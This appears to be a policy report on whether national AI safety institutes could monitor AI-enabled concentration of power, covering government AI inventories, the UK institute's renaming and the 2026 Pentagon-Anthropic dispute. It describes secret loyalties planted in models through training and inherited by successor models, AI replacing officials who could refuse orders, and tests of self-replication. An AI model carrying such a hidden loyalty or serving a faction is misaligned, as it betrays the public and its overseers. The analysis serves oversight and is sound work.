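# National AI safety institutes as possible hosts for monitoring AI-enabled concentration of power

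## What are AI safety institutes, and what would monitoring AI power involve?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network of such bodies. Their staff mostly examine whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

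Some researchers worry about a different danger, that AI might let a small group in a company or government escape the checks that now limit what it can do. Someone should monitor that risk, and an institute that already has access to unreleased models and employs people who understand them is an obvious candidate. But the institute is part of a government, and the ministers who fund it may be among those gaining power, so it is much less clear that it could report on them credibly.

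AI power concentration means a few people, firms or offices using AI to gain control over others in ways that weaken existing checks on their power. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who has written several of the main texts on the subject, defines it more strongly in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, as a small group coming to "amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". The weaker definition suits monitoring better, because publishing a report would do little once a group already held that much power. A monitor is a body that regularly gathers evidence on AI power concentration and publishes what it finds. Its host is the organisation that employs its staff, funds it and is legally responsible for it.

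### How AI could concentrate power

Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and the research organisation Forethought published it in April 2025. Much of its argument rests on the fact that rulers need other people. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and clerks to keep the ministries running. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems do enough of that work, people lose the chance to refuse, and an army whose machines obey the head of government regardless of the law has lost one of the oldest protections against a coup. But a coup doesn't always need many soldiers. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile for readers choosing a career, that a few battalions were enough in several past coups because they persuaded other troops to stay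 out of it.

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has tried to make its models refuse some orders, as people might. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, compares the model to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* essay, singles out this passage as especially striking. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such refusal is a real safeguard if training works as intended. However, a government with enough leverage could still ask some supplier for a model without it, and outsiders would not learn from a published constitution whether the supplier had agreed.

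A secret loyalty is harder to detect. Someone with access to the training process makes the model secretly serve an executive, a faction in a ministry or a foreign state, while it appears to behave as its buyers expect. If the model then helps build its successors, it can plant the loyalty in them too, so a single act of tampering inside a company might affect the models an army uses several generations later. Hadshar warns in the 80,000 Hours profile that even rigorous testing could miss such a loyalty.

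Power can also concentrate around AI systems that only a small group may use. Companies already run some models internally without releasing them. If those models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the leading developer may gain a growing advantage, as may the few people who decide what its internal systems work on. They could assign the equivalent of a huge expert staff to hacking, persuasion or military planning while everyone else had only weaker models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on such internal use, describes how economic power might build up this way without outsiders seeing any warning sign. It also raises the possibility that governments come to depend on a company's systems for strategic work, giving the company power it never set out to take.

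Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask developers to write rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties, guard against tampering and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They want governments to make these measures compulsory and build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. They also want governments to ensure that official AI serves no partisan interest, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. They oppose merging AI development into one central project unless other risks require it. The audits for secret loyalties are fairly close to what AI safety institutes already do. Checking the rules on military command would be very different from their current work, because it means inspecting a government's behaviour rather than a company's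 product.

One objection to focusing on coups is that they almost never happen in mature democracies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), citing work by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo and others, points out that democracies now erode more often through executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens courts, opponents and the press one step at a time, often by legal means. A monitor that looked only for signs of a coup could publish reassuring reports for years while this went on.

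The objection applies more to the title of *AI-Enabled Coups* than to the mechanisms it describes. Replacing reluctant officials with compliant software helps a leader whether the aim is to seize power next month or to escape oversight slowly. In the slow case, though, the evidence worth collecting is gradual and mostly lawful. A sceptic could also doubt that people would put up with the slow version. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which society slides into disempowerment with little resistance, and expects backlash, institutional constraint and conflict in at least some places. That seems right, but people can only push back against what they know about, which is most of the case for having a monitor. Hadshar similarly expects those who have power today, including voters and the media, to defend it if they can tell what is going on.

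### What a monitor would track

A monitor would want to know who at a company can use its strongest unreleased models, how long they have access before anyone else does, and whether one executive could change a model's training without a second person's approval. It would also want to know the total computing power and, more importantly, who controls it.

Surveillance is a natural place to start monitoring the state's use of AI. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance. A monitor could therefore track how many people a surveillance programme covers per official it employs, and whether that ratio jumps. It could also record which decisions on visas, benefits or prosecutions no longer go through a person who can block them. In the armed forces, it would check how many autonomous weapons one commander can direct and who can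 countermand that commander's orders.

Monitoring would also cover the links between companies and governments, such as contracts that loosen a model's safeguards for an official customer, staff who move back and forth, and ministries that can no longer function without one supplier. The 80,000 Hours profile gives an invented example in which a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees AI, and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. An inspector would need to examine the two together to see the problem, because separately Apex would look like a successful contractor and the council like a properly constituted public body.

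Companies are easier to monitor than the state. A legislature can require them to answer questions, and a public body that embarrasses a company does not normally lose its budget for it. Ministries hold the evidence about the state and can classify it. An AI law may also contain a national-security exclusion, which exempts military, defence or intelligence uses from its duties. Even if the monitor obtains the evidence, it has to publish findings about the people who may have appointed its director and who decide next year's funding.

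A public body that monitors AI companies but leaves the state to others is less safe than it might seem. Hadshar acknowledges that more government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a related worry, although they reject the assumptions about superintelligence behind much of this debate. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things worse. In slides on the paper, Narayanan writes that many of the proposed defences "require a concentration of both corporate and government power". He and Kapoor favour resilience instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes resilience as spreading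 defences across society rather than relying on a single chokepoint.

A monitor that can only gather and publish facts is not a drastic measure in this sense. But a detailed private file on what each company's best models can do, and who controls them, would be very useful to an official with bad intentions. The file is safer to keep if the monitor publishes its findings and examines the state as carefully as it examines the companies.

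### The first institutes and their network

The British government had something like the danger of AI-enabled concentration of power in mind when it founded its institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) opens with a foreword by Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, who warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". She announced a broad mission for the institute, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce set up earlier that year, and its first job was to evaluate AI models.

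A model evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Testers pick a capability that worries them, such as finding security flaws in software, and write tasks that serve as proxies for it. They run the model on the tasks, often many times and with tools attached, and compare its scores with those of earlier models or human experts. Other evaluations attack the model's safeguards to measure how much effort it takes to get a forbidden answer. Others put the model in a staged situation and look for deception. Testing is most useful before release, so institutes seek pre-deployment access, in which a developer lets an outside body test a model before the public can use it.

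The UK government gave its institute four early priorities for evaluation: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control over them. The list does not name Donelan's unaccountable power. The closest item is a phrase under societal impacts about effects on democracy and trust in institutions, but the plan was to study how AI systems affect society, not how officials use them. The government also said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

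The institute has since grown and is now called the AI Security Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and pre-deployment access to leading models. Its research now includes how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy. No comparable team appears to work on AI power concentration anywhere. When Hadshar wrote her profile in 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and fewer who did so full time. This difference in capacity helps explain why the institutes come to mind as hosts for monitoring.

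The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its current tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focus mainly on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on comparing American systems with those of adversaries.

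Other governments followed, and in November 2024 their institutes and offices met in San Francisco to found a network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and described them all as technical organisations. Some were standalone institutes and others were offices inside larger bodies, so membership doesn't indicate much about size or powers. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the group dropped the word "safety" from its name and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network now focuses on agreeing on good practice in evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI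 measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul on that subject.

The names have changed often enough to cause confusion.

| Body | Founding name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute, AISI (since February 2025) |
| The US center | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (2026) |
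| The network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, NAAIMES (since December 2025) |

MacKenzie reported at the time, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the US center stayed within NIST when it took its second name. Its latest name follows the wording of a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told all departments and agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The word "superintelligence" in the center's name is therefore not evidence of how capable the models it tests are.

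### Five tests for a host

Nobody designed these institutes to monitor AI-enabled concentration of power, so it makes sense to judge them, and any other possible host, by what the job requires. The main criteria are remit, access, independence, publication and competence.

A host meets the remit test if it may examine the state's own use of AI. Permission to test models is not enough, because an institute might be free to evaluate a model that an army has bought but have no authority to ask who in the army gives the model instructions.

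The host needs access to evidence from both companies and the state. Companies hold the model itself and records of its internal use, while the state holds contracts, deployment records and information about chains of command. Voluntary cooperation can produce much of this material in ordinary times, but it is least dependable when the evidence would embarrass whoever holds it, which is when a monitor needs it most.

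A host's independence depends on who funds it and who appoints and removes its head. A statutory footing helps: if an act of the legislature establishes the host and sets its duties and powers, a minister alone cannot abolish it or change them. But the statute offers little protection if the same minister still controls the host's budget and appoints its head.

One test of a host is whether it can publish without permission. A host that may report only to the minister is an adviser rather than a monitor, however good its evidence. Some information should stay secret, such as instructions for an attack, but it matters who decides what to withhold and whether readers can see that something was withheld. This test is hard to meet alongside the test of access. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these depend on very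 sensitive knowledge. A body close enough to the state to receive that knowledge will usually have accepted limits on what it may disclose.

Finally, competence is whether the host can measure AI-enabled concentration of power. Model evaluations measure a model's behavior, such as how often it completes an attack or gives way to pressure, but determining whether a minister has escaped a check on their power means examining people and offices. This requires someone who can read procurement contracts, orders of command and administrative statutes, working with someone who knows what the software can do.

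## What do governments disclose about their own use of AI?

The American and British governments publish lists of the AI systems their officials use. A monitor could start with these lists and supplement them with spending data and court files. But the lists cover civilian ministries much better than armed forces or intelligence agencies.

### The American inventory

The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the defence authorisation act for 2023 require US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides how they do this, and its current instructions are in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21*, this replaced a Biden-era memorandum and put more weight on removing barriers to adoption, but kept the inventories, a chief AI officer for each agency and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. At least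 once a year, each agency must post the uses it can release in a machine-readable file, and OMB combines them. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* is one such list.

The latest combined inventory, for 2025, contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 1,757, which means the number more than doubled. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 for 2024, which would make the growth about 69 percent. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflects both more AI use and better reporting. She also pointed to NASA, whose list had grown unusually fast. Most entries across government describe pilots or systems that are not yet in use.

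The figures also arrive late. Agencies were supposed to post their 2025 lists by 2 December 2025, but FedScoop reported that the lists had not appeared by then, after a government shutdown disrupted the schedule. A monitor could therefore use the inventory to study trends over several years, but not to warn about something that began last month.

Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This would normally include software that helps decide who gets a benefit, but not software that sorts an office's mail. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from the agencies' filings, counts 445 high-impact uses, about one in eight reported uses. For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system, assess its effects on people's rights, arrange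 an independent review, monitor the system and offer an appeal to anyone who receives an unfavorable decision. On each of these safeguards, roughly seven in ten agencies provided no information. These gaps do not prove that the safeguards are missing. Agencies had until April 2026 to put them in place, so some may not have finished when they filed.

A bigger weakness is that agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and the label brings them extra work. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That may be right if a person really makes each hiring decision. But an official who approves whatever the software recommends also counts as making the decision, and readers can learn little from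 the inventory about which of the two is happening. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration concluded that the agency needed better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to certify ordinary commercial software collectively instead of listing each use, unless a particular use is high-impact. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to make even that certification. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* describes the general duty to publish as applying "with limited exceptions". The exceptions cover few agencies, but those agencies hold a large share of the government's power.

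Parts of the Defense Department do publish information about their use of AI. *Defense Health Agency reports widespread AI adoption* (Dille, 2026) describes that agency's first annual report, which covers more than 400 AI projects in clinical care and administration. This shows that a large defence body can count its AI projects and publish the total. But the report is about health care, so it doesn't show how many drones a single officer commands.

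### The British standard

British public bodies report their algorithmic tools through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), filling in a template for each one. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes its two tiers, a plain summary for the public and a more detailed account for experts. The standard is mandatory for central government and applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines a tool as any product, application or device that uses complex algorithms on a specific problem, whether officials built it or bought it.

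The UK government had published 125 algorithmic transparency records at the latest count. It had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool it had identified in its departments as of March that year. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, it kept that promise, and more records are on the way. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that a department adopted after March 2025 or had failed to identify. The British count is not comparable with the 3,611 entries in the American inventory, which also includes pilots and internal uses that the British standard was not meant to capture.

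Departments can withhold some information. Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025) mentions a scope and exemptions policy, last updated in December 2024, that defines which tools officials must report and when. The standard also includes steps for protecting sensitive information. Journalists seeking what a department left out must rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for national security and for anything the intelligence agencies supplied.

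The two systems also differ in how easily a government could weaken or abandon them. The ATRS is government policy, so ministers could narrow or drop it without a vote in Parliament. An American president would need Congress to repeal the duty to keep an inventory, although OMB can redefine "high-impact" on its own. The EU has put a public register of high-risk AI into law, with exceptions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

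In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over two limits on how the department could use Claude. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the lawsuits that followed, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of Defense had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department was apparently content with these terms for some time, since it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company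 worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

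The department held that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. Thayer (2026) defends the department's view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

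Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation would imply that the company was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March, and the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

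Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused a statute Congress wrote to address sabotage by adversaries. Her evidence included an email that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei a day after the formal designation, saying "I think we are very close here". She left the department free to choose another supplier.

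The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under the other statute. It refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing. The court had not decided by 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The surviving designation keeps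 Claude out of defence contracts, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's work with other agencies.

Each side accused the other of taking power that did not belong to it. Hegseth claimed that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Anthropic argued in its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the appeals court had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Both accusations would concern a monitor, because a company that could switch off an army's software would have dangerous power, and so would a minister who could ruin a supplier for saying no. The evidence for the first is weaker here, because nobody disputed before Judge Lin that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Katsas's worry still applies to some extent despite that finding,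 since a model's training could make it refuse a task at a bad moment.

### Who held the facts

If a monitor had existed in autumn 2025, the federal inventory would not have helped it find out whether the department was removing suppliers' limits on using their models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The monitor would have needed to see the contracts and learn how the department meant to use the models and who was making the decisions.

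| Fact | Who held it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in Anthropic's terms | The department, Anthropic and partner companies that supplied Claude | Unnamed sources in the press, Amodei's statement of 26 February, then sworn declarations |
| The "any lawful use" policy | The department | Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January |
| Draft clauses from the negotiations | Anthropic and the department | Emails and declarations in the court file |
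| Who recommended the designation, and why | The department | Papers that it disclosed after Anthropic sued |
| How other agencies carried out Trump's order | Each agency | Some announcements, and internal messages in the court file |
| Intended and actual military uses | The department | Mostly still secret |

The drafts matter because the two sides described them differently. The department justified the designation partly by saying that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. Michael later explained under oath that he meant an offer Anthropic made at a December meeting, to let the department call the company in real time and ask for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The LessWrong post *Anthropic vs DoW 6* quotes another draft, from Anthropic's sworn account, in which the company disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. A reader with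 both can see how an offer of flexibility might look like a demand for control, but in February the public had little more than social media posts to go on.

The papers also show that the written risk assessment came after the punishment, which a monitor would want to know. Michael's four-page memorandum, which contains the government's entire rationale, is dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. One of the two formal determinations, dated 3 March, did not reach Anthropic until the 19th, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Hegseth wrote to several congressional committees when he made the designation, but his letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered.

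People outside the government know little about the uses themselves. Anthropic cannot see what the department types into Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the district court found that the company has no access to the scores. So some evidence about military use exists in a form that an inspector could read, but only the state controls the systems that hold it. The only information about an actual operation came from Michael, who complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in it. The court file does not record what the executive was worried about. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

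These details became public because one supplier refused and could afford to sue. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If so, their agreements produced no dispute, and so no sworn declarations or emails for a judge to examine. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Because Amodei runs a rival company, outsiders should not rely on his word, but checking his claim would require the contract and some evidence of how the safeguards work in practice, and the lawsuits were not about either.

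### What open records can measure

Civilian spending is probably the easiest thing to measure. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) analyses federal contracts and finds significant growth. A monitor could repeat this analysis each year and report how much of the money goes to the largest supplier, or how many agencies buy from only one supplier. The analysis would miss classified contracts and undercount AI bought as part of a larger software package.

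A monitor could also use the federal inventory to track how many high-impact uses each agency has and how many of them offer an appeal. These figures would be more informative than the total number of uses, which rises whenever an agency lists another pilot, and would come close to showing which decisions no person can block any more. Too many fields are currently blank for the figures to mean much. The British records describe individual tools in more depth, so they are better for case studies than for tracking trends.

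Dependence on a single supplier is harder to measure, but a rough measure could be the time a department would need to replace its main AI supplier. Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's products, even while calling the company a threat to national security. A monitor could ask every department for an estimate, but should treat the answers with some caution, because a minister in a dispute with a supplier has reasons to understate the time needed.

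Open records may also become less complete as AI takes over more paperwork. In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). This is partly practical, since nobody needs to keep every chatbot query. But an investigator trying to reconstruct how an official reached a decision may find that the official's exchanges with the software no longer exist.

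Public records cannot provide the indicators for military use and secret surveillance, such as the number of autonomous weapons under one commander. They also cannot show whether a supplier has loosened a model's safeguards for a classified customer. Better inventories would not change this, because the departments that have this information are not required to file inventories. A monitor would need staff with security clearances and a legal right to read those departments' records.

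## What did the UK institute's change of name alter?

The UK institute already works with Britain's security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so it could plausibly employ inspectors who need security clearance. But ministers decide what it studies. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both subjects matter when monitoring AI-enabled concentration of power, because a government can use AI to single out a group of citizens for harsher treatment or to find its critics.

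### The announcement of February 2025

Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The UK government put both safety and security in scope when it introduced the institute.

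Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would now concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The release rules out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and in it Kyle also promises that the institute's work "won't change".

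Both statements can be true only if the institute had never focused on bias, which is roughly what the government argued. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the same release that its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities its staff had always had. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) was less definite about the past and said only that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

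Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, compared Hogarth's claim that security always came first with the institute's work. He found that the institute had explicitly addressed the manipulation of public opinion and the risk that AI in transport or emergency services might reinforce social biases, and had invited grant applications on these topics. Hogarth may be right about the priority given to security, but the institute had also taken on other subjects, at its founder's request.

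Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. In the best-known Australian and Dutch cases, governments used automated systems to help pursue benefit claimants for money that many did not owe. Bias was therefore one of the few subjects in the old remit that could have led the UK institute to examine a ministry. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact argued that if the government stopped looking at what data goes into AI models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

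Birtwistle also asked who would deal with bias if the institute did not. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle names the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and his department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. As Kyle describes them, neither involves investigating how a ministry uses AI.

Meyer suspected that Britain was falling into line with the Trump administration. That week it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle attributed the change to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. There is also a decent case for a narrow focus, since a small body that studies everything may do little of it well. *Britain's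 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting technical talent despite paying less than companies do.

Kyle described the danger differently from his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. In 2023 she had warned of unaccountable power in the hands of a few, who could in principle include officials. Kyle spoke of people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which casts the institutions as potential victims. None of this suggests that he wanted to protect ministers from scrutiny.

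He also told Onwurah that he had "instructed the Institute" to take the lead in testing models from any country, open or closed. The instruction is sensible, but another science secretary could just as easily instruct the institute not to study a subject, and no statute would prevent it.

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated the agreement, but the department whose institute tested Anthropic's models was now also helping to bring them into government. If a monitor in that department had found that ministries were becoming too dependent on Anthropic, it would have been criticising its own minister's policy.

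### What happened to the research

Kyle's promise that the work would not change holds up better for some subjects than for others.

| Subject | In 2023 | In February 2025 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | A priority | The main focus | Cyber evaluations of new models such as Claude Mythos Preview |
| Loss of human control | A priority | A future risk to take seriously | Tests of whether models can copy themselves |
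| AI's influence on people | Part of societal impacts | Not mentioned by name | A study of whether AI systems admit to being AI |
| Bias | Among the harms Sunak named | Outside the focus | Left to other government programmes |

RealityTest checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, in five languages and in both text and speech. Its tests are based on how real users try to find out whether they are talking to a machine. The AI Security Institute published it in June 2026 under the heading "Human Influence", but it is research on societal impacts. The institute has also analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what people do with the agents. That study is closer to a monitor's work than most model evaluations, because it examines how people use AI as well as what AI can do.

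The institute remained interested in the risk of AI escaping human control, although Meyer feared in 2025 that it had lost interest in that too. Kyle warned in his letter to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures skills that a model would need to replicate itself across computers or to speed up AI research.

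The announcement probably mattered most for bias. None of the three documents from February 2025 names a study that the institute had to end, so the change is visible mainly in how ministers describe its job. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government whip in the House of Lords, listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. She didn't mention bias, but she also left out research on human influence, which was continuing, so her list is weak evidence of what the researchers had stopped doing.

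Lloyd also explained the government's wider policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, using data protection, competition and equality law. On this view, someone worried about a ministry's software should complain to one of those regulators. That is reasonable for a single unfair decision, but it works less well for AI power concentration, because the evidence may be split between a ministry's contracts and a company's unreleased models, and each regulator sees only the part its own law covers.

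### Who directs the institute now

The government has reorganised its ministries since Kyle's announcement, and it is not obvious which one now runs the institute. Science is now part of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, belongs to both that department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. At the end of November 2026, the institute's website still listed it under the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

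In practice the Cabinet Office seems to be closely involved. It announced the institute's latest senior appointment, and Narayan issued his September statement to Parliament on AI incidents through it. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has created a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This gives the institute a better chance of being heard than a research unit deep inside a science ministry would have, but it also puts the institute closer to the people a monitor might have to criticise.

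Henry de Zoete is the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell is its director of research. Jade Leung was appointed to the senior post of vice-chair. Until the end of September 2026, she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she gave up both full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She is now also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The AI Taskforce is a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce, from which the institute grew.

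Such a combination makes sense for a body that exists to advise the government, because its findings reach policymakers through someone who understands them. It would be a problem for a monitor, because someone in Leung's position would be helping to lead a body that reports on policies she had helped to make. As the prime minister's adviser, she worked on AI in the public sector and in national security, and Narayan credits her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine. Conflicts of interest can also involve companies. In September, Onwurah asked the government how it had decided that Matt Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic.

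The institute's future funding is hard to work out. It reports £66 million a year. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for the institute. A host funded through such a package could lose some of its money without anyone outside government noticing.

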